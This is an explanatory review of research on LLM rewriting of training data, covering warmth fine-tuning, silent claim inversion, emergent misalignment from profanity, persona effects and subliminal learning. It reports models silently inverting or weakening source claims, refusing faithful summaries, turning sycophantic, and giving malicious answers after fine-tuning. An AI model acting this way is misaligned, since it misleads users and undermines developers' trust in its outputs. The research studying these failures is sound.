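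### What the measurements show about meaning

Abdulhai and colleagues mainly measured the distance between sentence embeddings, lists of numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Students' revisions moved their essays a short way in various directions. The models' revisions moved the essays further and mostly in the same direction, into a region that contained no human essays. The team concludes that the models changed the essays' meaning.

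However, embeddings also respond to vocabulary and formality. If a rewriter put all 86 essays into the same formal style and kept every claim, the essays would probably still move in a common direction. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) drew the opposite conclusion from a similar measure in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*. They had three older models polish human texts, found that 87 percent of the similarity scores between originals and rewrites were above 0.95, and took this as evidence that the core content had survived. This inference is not safe either, because exchanging "perks" and "drawbacks" in one sentence can reverse an argument but would probably have little effect on the embedding of a whole essay.

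The expert's feedback also accounts for much of the shift in the grammar condition. Grammar edits moved the essays by 0.010 to 0.013 on one embedding scale without the feedback, compared with 0.033 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.042 for GPT-5-mini with it. The feedback covered claims, evidence and reasoning as well as wording, so a model that changed the argument may have been following the expert's advice.

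Several other findings come from word counts rather than embeddings. Students' revisions typically changed the frequency of any part of speech, or of words for any emotion, by less than 5 percent. The models' general revisions had 40 to 60 percent fewer pronouns and 57 to 90 percent more adjectives. They also had 37 to 54 percent more positive words and 24 to 38 percent more negative ones. Nobody had requested these large changes of style, but word counts can't show whether the claims changed. The best evidence that claims changed comes from the individual examples, and the team did not count how many grammar edits altered a claim.

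In a separate experiment that measured people's conclusions more directly, Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 to work alone and allowed the other 55 to use GPT-4o-mini. Of those 55, 28 generated less than 40 percent of their text with the model. Among the other 27, the heavy users, the share of essays that took no side was 68.9 percent higher in relative terms than among people who worked alone.

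GPT-4o labelled each essay's position, so the result doesn't rely on embeddings. But participants decided how much to use the model, and those without a firm opinion may have used it more. They were also writing new essays, so the result suggests that a model tends towards balance when it supplies the arguments. It is weaker evidence about what a model does to a finished text.

### Rewritten texts become more alike

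Rewriting can also reduce differences between authors. Sourati and colleagues had GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and Llama 3 70B rewrite 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 computer science papers from before ChatGPT. They report that the variance of a writing-complexity score fell by 21 to 50 percent across datasets and models. It did not fall in every case, and it rose when Llama 3 corrected the grammar of the scientific texts.

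The team then trained classifiers to guess authors' traits from their original texts and applied them to the rewrites. For political affiliation, the classifiers' average score fell from 0.66 to 0.59, where random guessing scores 0.49. The new errors were lopsided, with the classifiers more often labelling Republicans as Democrats and younger authors as older.

Across a whole dataset, such shifts may together suggest a different kind of author from the people who wrote the originals.

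### Rewritten claims and fact-checking models

Wu, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?*, tested rewriting under an explicit ban on changing facts. They used sentences from scientific papers, each paired with a table or figure that supported it and an altered version that contradicted it. GPT-OSS 120B rewrote the sentences to correct their grammar, improve their fluency, match a conference's style, impress reviewers or sound more cautious. Every prompt included the instruction that changes "should be purely stylistic and decorative". In another condition, the model only inserted one cautious word, such as "approximately" or "seemingly".

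Eleven models with 2 to 38 billion parameters then judged each sentence ten times on whether the evidence supported it. The table shows how rewriting changed the percentage of "supported" verdicts, as a range across the 11 models. The last column shows how often people judged that the rewrite preserved the meaning.

| Rewriting | Change with supporting evidence (points) | Change with contradicting evidence (points) | Meaning preserved |
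|---|---|---|---|
| Correct grammar | −1.1 to +1.4 | −1.3 to +2.6 | Not tested |
| Impress reviewers | −6.5 to −0.4 | −2.4 to +1.0 | 74.5% |
| Sound more cautious | +1.8 to +6.2 | +2.4 to +9.0 | 78.1% |
| Insert one cautious word | +0.4 to +2.5 | +1.4 to +3.7 | 84.5% |

The cautious rewrites raised support in all 11 models, whichever evidence the model saw. Accuracy was mostly stable because the models usually gave the same verdict in nearly all ten runs, so a shift of a few points rarely changed the majority. Cautious rewrites reversed 4 to 16 percent of the majority verdicts, but grammar corrections also reversed 3 to 12 percent. Some of these reversals probably came from random variation between runs.

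A good fact-checker should judge some of these rewrites differently from the originals. "Approximately 46.6 percent" is true in more circumstances than "46.6 percent", so it is easier to support. Wu and colleagues therefore removed rewrites that placed a hedge just before a number, unit or comparison, and repeated the analysis for one model. With supporting evidence, the shift fell from 6.2 points to 5.5. They acknowledge that a simple filter cannot catch every change of meaning, so changed content could still explain part of the remaining shift.

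The human check has a similar problem. Four researchers on the team compared 282 rewrites with their originals and judged the meaning to be the same in 81.8 percent of their comparisons. But the share of rewrites marked as changed ranged from about 5 to 33 percent, depending on the annotator. Under their guidelines, adding "approximately" to a number was a change of fact, but replacing "consistently outperforms" with "arguably outperforms" was a change of tone. That replacement removes a claim, since a method can outperform another on average without doing so consistently, so the annotators would have found more changes under a stricter standard.

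Some of the largest shifts followed obvious changes of content. In the version meant to impress reviewers, a claim that a model "excelled in Writing" became a claim that it "attains peak performance on writing tasks". Support from one fact-checking model fell from 90 percent to zero. That drop may have been correct, because a model can excel without being at its peak.

### Sources that conflict with a model's training

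Models preserve a claim less reliably when it contradicts what they learned in training. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh et al., 2026) tested this with 940 pairs of short documents. Both documents in a pair used the same template, which presented a claim as the conclusion of a large study, and only the claim differed. One claim agreed with what models generally treat as true or acceptable, and the other conflicted with it. Any difference in how accurately a model reported the two documents therefore had to come from the claims.

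The main task was to summarise each document in one sentence. A faithful summary had to report the document's claim whether or not it was true, though it could add a separate note of disagreement. All 22 models and training checkpoints were less faithful when the claim conflicted with their training than when it agreed, by 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, with about 99 percent of its summaries faithful when the claim agreed with its training and 66.7 percent when it didn't. There was almost no gap on political, moral and other questions where models had no firm view.

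Some unfaithful summaries weakened "confirmed" to "claims" or appended a correction, and some models refused the task. The most serious failure was silent inversion, where the summary reported the opposite of the source without any sign of a change. On health misinformation, social bias and similar topics, Claude Sonnet refused 46.6 percent of the time and inverted the claim 1.3 percent of the time. Tulu 3 70B, an openly available model, inverted 6.2 percent of the claims before preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers, and 46.9 percent afterward. Inversions are harder to notice in a rewritten dataset than refusals, because finding them requires comparing the two texts.

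The gap also grew with model size, from 7.2 points in the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 to 26.1 in the 70-billion version. It was also larger in the bigger versions of OLMo 3 and Tulu 3. Zahraei and colleagues suggest that larger models have firmer beliefs, detect conflicts more reliably, and have been trained more strongly against repeating false or harmful claims. In an experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model, removing safety examples from the training data made it 7.5 points more faithful on safety topics after preference training, which supports the idea that safety training is part of the cause. Models were also unfaithful to false claims about ordinary facts and mathematics, and removing the safety examples did not help there.

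Copying is closer to stylistic rewriting than summarising is. When the prompt asked for a study's conclusion exactly as the document stated it, most of the open models had their smallest gaps, but Claude Sonnet's rose to 45.4 points. Seven models also summarised real posts containing health misinformation, 328 in all. With a simple prompt, between 37.2 and 45.7 percent of the summaries were unfaithful. Almost none reversed the claim, and most of the unfaithful ones weakened it. The posts asserted their claims less forcefully than the invented studies did, which may explain the difference.

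Telling models to report only what the document stated, and to add no knowledge, opinion or judgement of their own, improved faithfulness by a median of 8.8 points across 15 models, but five became less faithful. One of the five, Gemma 3 12B, had often reported a claim accurately and then added a disclaimer. The new instruction ruled out disclaimers, and the model's faithfulness fell.

Tests on uncontroversial text miss this problem because nearly every model rewrites faithfully when the text doesn't conflict with its training. In a dataset of 10,000 answers, 100 might contain a claim that does conflict. If the rewriter altered a third of those claims and made errors in 1 percent of the other answers, it would still preserve almost 99 percent of the dataset. A random check of 200 answers would include only about two of the 100 with conflicting claims, so a developer could easily conclude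 that the rewriter was reliable.

### Rewriting alignment data that contains mistakes or harmful statements

Alignment datasets often include false or harmful statements on purpose. A dataset that teaches a model to correct people needs users who are wrong. For example, a user might write "Antibiotics cured my flu last year, so I'd like some more", and the answer might explain that antibiotics don't work against viruses. If the rewriter changes the user's message to "I took antibiotics when I had flu last year", the answer corrects a claim the user never made. A model trained on many such examples might learn to correct people who haven't made a mistake.

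Preference data has a similar problem. It pairs a better answer with a worse one, and the worse answer may contain dangerous advice. A rewriter that softens the advice reduces the difference the student is meant to learn. Rewriting only the good answers would avoid this, but if only those answers are warm, the student can tell them apart by their warmth without learning anything about danger.

Zahraei and colleagues did not test stylistic rewriting, so their rates may not apply to it directly. But a stylistic rewriter also has to preserve claims that its training discourages, and it has more freedom with the wording than a model copying a sentence. Some developers may welcome corrections to false statements, as WRAP's rewriter may have made to web pages, but in alignment data a correction can remove the mistake that an example was about.

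### Training a rewriter to be faithful

Training can greatly reduce a rewriter's errors, at least on ordinary web text. Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, trained a 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many outputs and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Outputs scored higher for good writing, usefulness to the model in training, and faithfulness to the source.

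A paraphrase received the faithfulness reward only if it was sufficiently similar to the source on an automatic measure, kept the source's structure according to another model, and was no more than 1.25 times as long. The rewriter also turned documents into questions and answers, which a small model trained on 10,000 labelled examples classified as faithful or unfaithful.

Yu and Xiong then compared three rewriters on 1,000 new documents:

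| Rewriter | Faithful questions and answers | Average similarity of paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 0.68 |
| Trained without the faithfulness reward | 55.0% | 0.52 |
| Trained with it | 96.1% | 0.75 |

Before training, 57.0 percent of the question-and-answer outputs contained an answer that was wrong or unsupported by the source. The model was very small, so this figure is weak evidence about the rewriters that large developers use. The second row is more informative, because training without the faithfulness reward made paraphrases less similar to their sources than they were before training. Training can therefore improve a rewriter's writing while making it less faithful to the source.

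After training, the judge that had supplied the reward still classed 3.9 percent of the question-and-answer outputs as unfaithful. This judge was wrong in about 5 percent of validation cases, so the true error rate could be noticeably higher or lower. An independent comparison of names showed a smaller improvement. The share of outputs with a match of more than 80 percent rose from 62 to 76 percent. The rewritten text was still somewhat less varied than human text.

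The reward also had no part that specifically checked for hedges or presuppositions. A paraphrase that replaced "suggests" with "shows" would probably have passed the similarity test. Training may also work less well for claims that a model resists. When Zahraei and colleagues repeated preference training with faithful summaries of conflicting sources marked as the better answers, the gap fell only from 21.6 to 10.7 points.

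### Avoidable errors and changes the style requires

A change is avoidable if another rewrite could have followed the style instruction equally well without it. Correcting the grammar of the self-driving essay did not require reversing the comparison, and revising the crash essay did not require adding ice. Silent inversion is also avoidable, because no style requires stating the opposite of the source. But a more capable rewriter won't necessarily avoid it, since the larger models in Zahraei's experiments were less faithful.

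One of Wu and colleagues' prompts for a cautious tone asked for "softening strong claims" but prohibited changes to the facts. The rewriter could leave "46.6 percent" alone, but it couldn't make the text sound more cautious without reducing the writer's commitment somewhere. Cautious rewrites by a second model, Gemma 4 31B, raised one fact-checker's support by almost the same amount as the first rewriter's (5.6 and 5.4 points with supporting evidence). This suggests that the shift comes mainly from the requested style rather than from one model's errors.

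Concise rewriting also requires some loss, though the rewriter can choose what to lose. Sourati and colleagues give several versions of a story about a captive tied to a chair. The simple rephrasing mentions leather straps, a wooden chair and the narrator's wrists and legs. The concise version keeps the straps, the chair and the struggle but omits the materials and the wrists and legs, so a reader still understands the scene but would not know that the narrator's wrists were tied.

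A rewriter may change a text more than is needed to make it sound impressive. When the rewriter inserted one decorative word, such as "noteworthy", annotators judged the meaning unchanged 90 percent of the time, and support for the claims hardly changed. So the change from "excelled" to "peak performance" was probably avoidable.

Making an answer warmer can require new content, but a rewriter may also add claims that warmth doesn't require. A warm reply to a student who has failed an exam has to express some concern, even if the original answer expressed none. The rewriter can do this by adding "I'm sorry, that must be disappointing" and leaving the advice alone. Adding "I'm sure you'll pass next time" would sound just as warm, but it makes a prediction that the original answer did not.

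## What a model learns from answers rewritten only in tone

Fine-tuning a model on answers rewritten to sound warmer can make it less accurate, even when the rewriter is told to keep the content unchanged. The main evidence is *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, *Nature*, April 2026). Researchers disagree about whether the warmth itself causes the errors.

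### Five models trained to be warm

Ibrahim and colleagues started from ShareGPT, a public collection of about 100,000 conversations donated by ChatGPT users. They sorted the conversations by the kind of request (factual, creative, technical, advice, refusal and other) and sampled equally from each kind, which gave them 1,617 conversations with 3,667 answers. They then had GPT-4o rewrite every answer to be warmer, with instructions to preserve its exact meaning, content and factual accuracy.

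The rewriting prompt appears in an earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025). The prompt forbids changes to factual details and "core content", but it also asks the rewriter to reassure and encourage users, validate their feelings and use "we" to build a connection, which will often require new content.

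The team fine-tuned five models on the warm answers: Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o. They measured a text's warmth by comparing how likely it was to follow phrases such as "My friend said" with how likely it was to follow phrases such as "The stranger said". Warmth rose sharply during the first two passes over the data and then levelled off, so they compared each model after two passes with its original version.

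They tested the models on four sets of questions, which the models answered in their own words and GPT-4o scored. Errors rose on all four:

- by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions reworded to sound like a relative asking for help
- by 8.4 points on TruthfulQA
- by 5.4 points on Disinfo, a set of questions about conspiracy theories
- by 4.9 points on TriviaQA, a general knowledge test.

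These figures average 6.8 points. The increase was 7.43 points in a regression that adjusted for the model and the test. That increase is large compared with the original models' error rates, which ranged from 4 to 35 percent.

Some of the warm models' mistakes are odd. When asked which war without American participation had the most casualties, GPT-4o named the Second World War and added that the United States "played a significant role in it". When asked who resigned as leader of the Scottish National Party in July 2000, Mistral-Small apologised for an earlier mix-up, thanked the user for a correction the user hadn't made, and then named the wrong person.

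The warm models did about as well as the originals on two common benchmarks, a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge (MMLU) and a set of school mathematics problems (GSM8K). The one exception was Llama-8b, which lost 8.6 points on MMLU. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. A developer who ran only these tests would probably have concluded that the rewriting had changed only the style.

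### The average rise and the range of 10 to 30 points

The paper's abstract reports a rise in errors of 10 to 30 percentage points, well above the average of 7.43. The average is for questions with nothing added, while the range seems to describe the models and situations where errors rose most. Ibrahim and colleagues created these situations by adding sentences to the questions, such as "Today has been difficult" or "I think the answer is London".

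| Added to the question | Extra errors by warm models (points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.43 |
| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.24 |
| High or low stakes | 7.42 |
| Any emotion | 8.87 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

These figures are averages over five models whose results differed widely. In the preprint's breakdown by model and situation, the gaps range from 0.25 points (Llama-8b, plain questions) to 27.54 points (Qwen-32b, sad users with a false belief). Only about a third of the gaps reach 10 points, so "10 to 30" describes the worst results rather than the typical one. Nearly all the gaps of that size belong to Qwen-32b and Mistral-Small, while those for GPT-4o are mostly between 2 and 8 points.

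The table also shows that sycophancy explains only part of the gap. The gap is about 11 points when the user states a false belief, but it is already about 7 points, roughly two thirds as large, when the user expresses no opinion.

### Three explanations

One explanation is that the rewriter altered the claims or their certainty. GPT-4o may have softened corrections, left out warnings or replaced a flat "no" with something more encouraging. The students would then have learned inaccuracies that the rewriting introduced.

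Another possible explanation is that a warm tone is evidence of an accommodating speaker, and the model imitates that speaker's other behaviour too. Ibrahim and colleagues expected warmth and accommodation to be linked because people who want to seem warm often avoid contradicting others. Imitation could also explain some of the errors on plain questions, if the model is imitating a supportive friend who knows less than an expert.

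A third possibility is that the rewriter left traces in the text that are unrelated to warmth. These could be visible, like shorter answers or stock phrases, or they could be patterns that no reader would notice.

The explanations make different predictions:

| Change to the experiment | If the content changed | If the model inferred a speaker | If the rewriter left traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct every altered claim and hedge in the warm answers | Extra errors disappear | Extra errors remain | Extra errors remain |
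| Ask the original model to be warm, without training | No extra errors | Extra errors, especially with sad or mistaken users | No extra errors |
| Have the same rewriter produce faithful neutral paraphrases | No extra errors | No extra errors | Extra errors |
| Have people write faithful warm answers | No extra errors | Extra errors remain | Extra errors disappear |

More than one explanation could be true at once, and each could account for part of the 7.43 points.

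### What the cold models and the other controls show

The most informative control was a set of cold models. Ibrahim and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the answers to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral, then fine-tuned Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on them. Depending on the model and situation, the cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. They made fewer errors than the warm models in every condition, and the difference was statistically significant in 79 percent of conditions. So for these three models, fine-tuning on these conversations does not by itself explain the warm models' extra errors. A trace that GPT-4o leaves in everything it rewrites probably doesn't explain them either, because GPT-4o rewrote both sets of answers.

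According to the preprint, the team made the cold answers by removing the warmth from the warm ones. If the warm rewriting had introduced many false facts, the cold answers should have inherited most of them, yet the cold models did not get worse. This is evidence against wrong facts as the cause of the losses. It is much weaker evidence against lost certainty or unearned agreement as causes, because the team prompted GPT-4o to remove reassurance and validation when it wrote the cold answers. A sentence such as "you're right to think so" might have been in the warm set and missing from the cold one.

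The team's check of the rewriting doesn't establish that the content stayed the same either. They compared 50 warm answers with the originals to make sure, according to the preprint, that GPT-4o had completed the task, a looser standard than comparing every claim and hedge. Even if all 50 were faithful, about 6 percent of the 3,667 answers, or roughly 200, could still contain changes in content.

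The cold version of GPT-4o is a weaker control than the cold versions of Qwen-32b and Llama-70b, which were trained with the same settings as their warm versions. OpenAI lets customers adjust the learning rate, which determines how far each training step moves the model, only through a multiplier. The team set this to 0.25 for the warm GPT-4o and 0.1 for the cold one, because cold training was unstable at higher values. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026), Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues found that changing the learning rate affects a model's behaviour outside the training domain mainly by changing how strongly it learns the trained behaviour. The cold GPT-4o may therefore have had fewer side effects partly because its learning rate was lower.

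Response length explains little of the effect. The warm models' answers were shorter (734 characters on average, compared with 877), but adjusting for this only reduced the effect from 7.43 to 6.99 points. Refusals may matter more for some models. On three of the four tests, the scoring left out questions that a model declined to answer. The original Llama-70b declined 633 of 14,000 medical prompts and the warm version only 50, so the warm version was scored on some questions that the original had declined. If those were unusually hard, they would account for part of its medical losses, though at most about 4 points.

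Finally, the team gave the original models a system prompt (standing instructions that apply to a whole conversation) asking for warmth. This involved no rewritten data, so neither altered content nor the rewriter's traces can explain the result. When users expressed false beliefs, accuracy fell by up to 14 points for Qwen-32b and 12 for Llama-70b, but the effect was smaller and less consistent than with fine-tuning. On average in the preprint, Qwen-32b lost 4 points on plain questions and 9 when the user had a false belief, as the speaker explanation predicts. Llama-70b, however, gained 4 points on plain questions. A warm tone can evidently make some models more accommodating without any training, but the result doesn't show how much of the fine-tuning effect has the same cause.

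### Training on the original answers

Ibrahim and colleagues did not report training any model on the original ShareGPT answers. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) added this control in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They trained three models, each with about 8 billion parameters, on the original answers from 15,870 ShareGPT conversations and, separately, on warm rewrites of those answers. The table shows the models' scores on the three tests that both teams used in a similar form.

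| Test | Model | Before training (%) | After original answers (%) | After warm answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Llama 3.1 | 74 | 65 | 65 |
| | Qwen3 | 82 | 73 | 76 |
| | DeepSeek-R1 | 73 | 70 | 71 |
| TriviaQA | Llama 3.1 | 66 | 64 | 60 |
| | Qwen3 | 54 | 49 | 45 |
| | DeepSeek-R1 | 49 | 35 | 44 |
| MedQA | Llama 3.1 | 59 | 57 | 56 |
| | Qwen3 | 66 | 63 | 62 |
| | DeepSeek-R1 | 68 | 58 | 59 |

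Every score fell after training, but models trained on the warm answers did no worse on average than models trained on the originals. Shi and colleagues attribute most of the drop to a mismatch between the training data from ShareGPT, which consists of long, casual conversations, and the tests, which consist of single questions.

This is a serious objection to comparing a warm model only with an untrained one, but it doesn't show that warmth is harmless. Shi and colleagues used about ten times as many conversations as Ibrahim and colleagues used for their open models, and twice the learning rate, so general damage from training could have hidden a smaller effect of tone. Shi and colleagues also used versions of these tests that were multiple-choice or required an exact match, which leaves little room for a model to soften an answer or be vague. Their test of sycophancy could hardly have detected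 an increase, because the untrained models already sided with the user in 94 to 96 percent of cases.

The choice of models also matters. In the preprint, warm training hardly lowered Llama-8b's score on plain questions but lowered it by 13 points when the user was sad. A test of small models on plain questions could easily miss an effect like this. Shi and colleagues added emotional sentences to questions in another experiment, but they used models trained on different data. With those sentences added, a warm Llama lost 5 points on TriviaQA and the untrained one lost 4.

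The two studies are consistent if both the conversations and the tone matter, and their relative importance depends on the model and the amount of training. The cold models are the main reason to think that tone matters in larger models. Llama-70b improved after training on cold versions of the same conversations, which should not have happened if unsuitable conversations were the whole problem.

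### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A better experiment would train copies of one model on four versions of the same answers:

1. the original answers
2. neutral paraphrases by the same rewriter, in which people have corrected every altered claim, implication and hedge
3. warm rewrites corrected in the same way
4. warm rewrites exactly as the rewriter produced them.

Let $E$ be a model's error rate after training on each version. The total effect of warm rewriting then splits into three parts:

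$$E_{\text{warm}} - E_{\text{original}} = (E_{\text{warm}} - E_{\text{corrected}}) + (E_{\text{corrected}} - E_{\text{neutral}}) + (E_{\text{neutral}} - E_{\text{original}})$$

The first bracketed term is the effect of altered content, the second is the effect of warmth when the content is the same, and the third is the effect of the rewriter's general traces. With hypothetical error rates of 20, 21, 25 and 27 percent, in the order of the list, altered content would account for 2 percentage points, warmth for 4 and traces for 1.

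The estimated effect of warmth could still partly reflect traces that the rewriter leaves only when it writes warmly. To test for this, the experimenters could repeat the study with a different rewriter and with answers written by people. They would also need identical settings, several random seeds for each version, and questions from sad and mistaken users as well as plain questions.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as a skilled therapist might offer. This would directly test whether models infer what kind of person is speaking. If they do, a few hundred such answers should help a lot, because they are evidence that this warm speaker doesn't give in. If the problem is altered content elsewhere in the dataset, these answers should help less.

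None of this is beyond a small research group. At five minutes per answer, correcting 3,667 warm rewrites would take about 300 hours.

### Answers rewritten to include swearing

*Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code*, a small experiment from 2025, used a stricter check on content and a very different style. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad data, such as insecure computer code, makes a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. The experiment tested whether a change of writing style could have a similar effect if the content stayed the same.

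The experimenter had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model write about random Wikipedia topics, and another model rewrote the answers with frequent swearing but the same facts and advice. Some rewrites also included hostility or other unwanted content, so two models reviewed every pair of answers and rejected rewrites that insulted the reader, added speculation, changed facts or disparaged a people or place. About 2,000 rewrites passed both reviews and went into the training data. A manual check of 30 found them satisfactory.

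The experimenter fine-tuned one copy of Llama on the swearing answers and another on the originals, then asked both the open-ended questions from the research on insecure code. The automatic evaluator gave very low ratings to harmless answers that contained swear words. Switching to another evaluator model and telling it to ignore profanity reduced this bias but didn't eliminate it. So the experimenter read the 75 lowest-rated answers and judged only 10 clearly malicious and another 2 selfish but not malicious. The copy trained on the originals gave no malicious answers.

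Most of the other answers were ones that a person who swears a lot might give. They were rude, blunt or politically radical, and one told a bored user to stop complaining and be more specific. Even the harmful ones resembled ordinary bad behaviour more than the cartoonishly evil answers of models trained on insecure code. This pattern is consistent with the model having inferred a type of speaker from the swearing.

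The double filter makes altered content a less likely explanation here than in the warmth study, and the copy trained on original answers rules out fine-tuning in general as the cause. But the experiment involved one small model and one main judge, who knew which model had written the answers. The filters were also language models and may have missed subtle hostility. The ten malicious answers suggest an effect but are too few to measure it.

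A biased judge can distort any test of learner-level neutrality. If the judge treats style as content, a harmless change of style will look like a change in values. The judge could also be too lenient towards a pleasant style. Ibrahim and colleagues compared GPT-4o's scores with those of two human raters on 235 answers and found 86 and 90 percent agreement, which is reassuring but doesn't rule out a small bias.

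### Old names for birds

Wording can also suggest when a speaker lived. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), Betley and colleagues trained models on outdated bird names. According to *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026), the models took on a 19th-century persona and behaved as if they believed they lived in that century.

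An old bird name and its modern replacement can refer to the same species, so swapping them need not change any claim about birds. But few people today use the old names, so a whole dataset of them is strong evidence of an older speaker. The experiment shows how a change of wording can leave literal claims unchanged and still affect what a model says about other subjects. It also avoids the main difficulty with the warmth study, because the old names contain no reassurance or softened corrections that could explain the result.

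Ordinary-looking data can have side effects too, not just data that looks strange, such as a dataset full of obsolete bird names. Ye and colleagues cite Anthropic's discovery that a business skills dataset had made Claude Opus 4.7 less honest. They also built thousands of normal-looking datasets that cause unexpected behaviour, and asked machine-learning researchers to predict the effects of 64 datasets. The researchers were right in 63 percent of trials, where guessing would have given 50 percent. A frontier model was right in 86 percent. The team designed most of its datasets to be surprising, so the effects of typical data are probably easier to predict. Even so, reading a rewritten dataset carefully is not a reliable way to predict what a model will learn from it.

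### Evidence for personas inside models

The speaker explanation fits a broader theory of how assistants work. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that pretraining teaches a language model to simulate many different characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, fine-tuning on warm answers changes which character the model plays, as well as adding phrases.

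Some of the evidence comes from models' activations, the lists of numbers a model computes as it processes text. A persona feature is a pattern in these numbers that becomes stronger when the model expresses a certain trait. Researchers can find one by subtracting the average activations for answers that don't show the trait from the average for answers that do. If adding the pattern while the model is writing strengthens the trait, or subtracting it weakens the trait, the pattern helps to produce the behaviour and is not merely a sign of it. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes earlier work that used such features to monitor and steer how fine-tuning changes a model's persona.

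Other evidence comes from behaviour. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned to play a sycophantic character in one subject area also agreed and deferred too much in others, including health, careers and car maintenance. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) links agreeableness and sycophancy more directly. In that study, models played characters with different levels of agreeableness, and in 9 of 13 models the more agreeable characters were significantly more sycophantic. The correlation was 0.87 in Llama 3.1 8B but −0.48 in GPT-OSS 20B, so the link is common but not universal.

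These findings make the speaker explanation plausible but don't prove it for warm models. Ibrahim and colleagues tested their models' behavior but did not examine their activations. A stronger test would be to look for a feature associated with agreeing too readily in a warm model and its cold counterpart. If the feature were stronger in the warm model, and subtracting it restored the accuracy without removing the warmth, the explanation would have good support.

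Training a model to speak like a different person may not change which statements it represents as true. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, trained a simple classifier to tell true statements from false ones using a model's activations. They scored statements on a scale where false ones average 0 and true ones average 1. Then they fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B to play historical figures such as Darwin and scored false statements that those figures would have believed. The scores rose by only 0.05, although the model played the roles convincingly. When challenged, it defended the false beliefs only 14 percent of the time.

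Emergent misalignment appeared to have a greater effect on what the model internally treats as true. In a version of the same model with emergent misalignment, scores for false statements denying historical atrocities or praising those responsible rose by 0.28, and the model defended false claims 56 percent of the time. The two experiments used different false statements, and the classifier may be measuring something slightly different from belief, such as how plausible a sentence sounds. But the contrast is large enough to suggest that some fine-tuning mostly changes what a model says, while other fine-tuning also changes what it internally treats as true.

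It is therefore safer to say that the bird names changed a model's apparent beliefs. Similarly, a warm model that tells a sad user the Earth is flat may still represent the claim as false. The user gets a wrong answer either way, but the difference matters for repairing the model, because getting it to state what it already represents as true should be easier than teaching it the truth again.

### Style and safety behaviour

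Training on a particular style can also weaken a model's safety behaviour, such as refusing dangerous requests, even if none of the training examples is harmful. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* notes that fine-tuning on harmless data can erode safety in general, so the effect of the style has to be separated from the effect of fine-tuning itself. In a rough comparison using Shi and colleagues' control, the share of safe responses was lower after training on warm answers than on the original ones for Llama (79 against 84 percent) and DeepSeek-R1 (86 against 89), but slightly higher for Qwen3 (89 against 87). These differences are small and inconsistent, so they are weak evidence that warmth in particular makes models less safe.

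Ibrahim and colleagues found no such weakening, possibly because about a sixth of their conversations came from the "refusal" category, which they included partly to avoid teaching the models to stop refusing. The models therefore saw warm refusals as well as warm help. A model trained only on warm help could learn that a warm speaker agrees to every request.

Shi and colleagues tested a remedy that varies the tone with the subject. Their "adaptive" training data uses a direct tone for facts and mathematics, a firm one for correcting users, a professional one for medical and safety questions, and warmth only for emotional support. They compared it with uniformly warm data in six pairs of models, using both the ShareGPT conversations and a smaller dataset matched to the tests. In all six pairs, the adaptive model scored higher on a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under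 pressure. On harmful requests, the adaptive models were safer in three pairs and less safe in the other three. Matching tone to subject seems to help with honesty, but it doesn't reliably keep models refusing harmful requests.

Mukherjee and colleagues tested a different approach, which limits the part of the model that training can change. They measured how often models showed a trained persona inside the training domain ($r_{\text{in}}$) and outside it ($r_{\text{out}}$), and found an approximately straight line after converting each rate to a position on the normal curve:

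$$\Phi^{-1}(r_{\text{out}}) \approx a + b\,\Phi^{-1}(r_{\text{in}})$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the conversion, and $a$ and $b$ are the line's intercept and slope. With invented values of $a = -1$ and $b = 0.8$, a model that shows the persona 84 percent of the time in the training domain would show it about 42 percent of the time elsewhere. If weaker training lowered the rate in the training domain to 50 percent, the rate elsewhere would fall to about 16 percent. A lower learning rate or shorter training mostly moves a model along this line, reducing both the side effects and the intended behaviour.

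Fine-tuning only the later layers of the model reduced how far unsafe behaviour spread beyond the training domain, though models still learned it strongly within that domain. The same restriction might let a developer train a warm voice with fewer side effects. But warmth is meant to appear in every domain, and the restriction could weaken it outside the training domain along with the unwanted behaviour.

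## Traces of the rewriting model that survive a faithful paraphrase

A student model can pick up a trait of the model that rewrote its training data, even if every rewritten sentence is a faithful paraphrase. This is a case of subliminal learning, in which a trait passes from a teacher to a student through data that has nothing to do with the trait. Alex Cloud and colleagues first reported subliminal learning in 2025. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the usual experiment in four steps:

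1. Researchers give the teacher a trait, for example with a system prompt telling it to love cats.
2. They collect its responses to unrelated requests.
3. They fine-tune a student on those requests and responses.
4. They ask the student about the trait.

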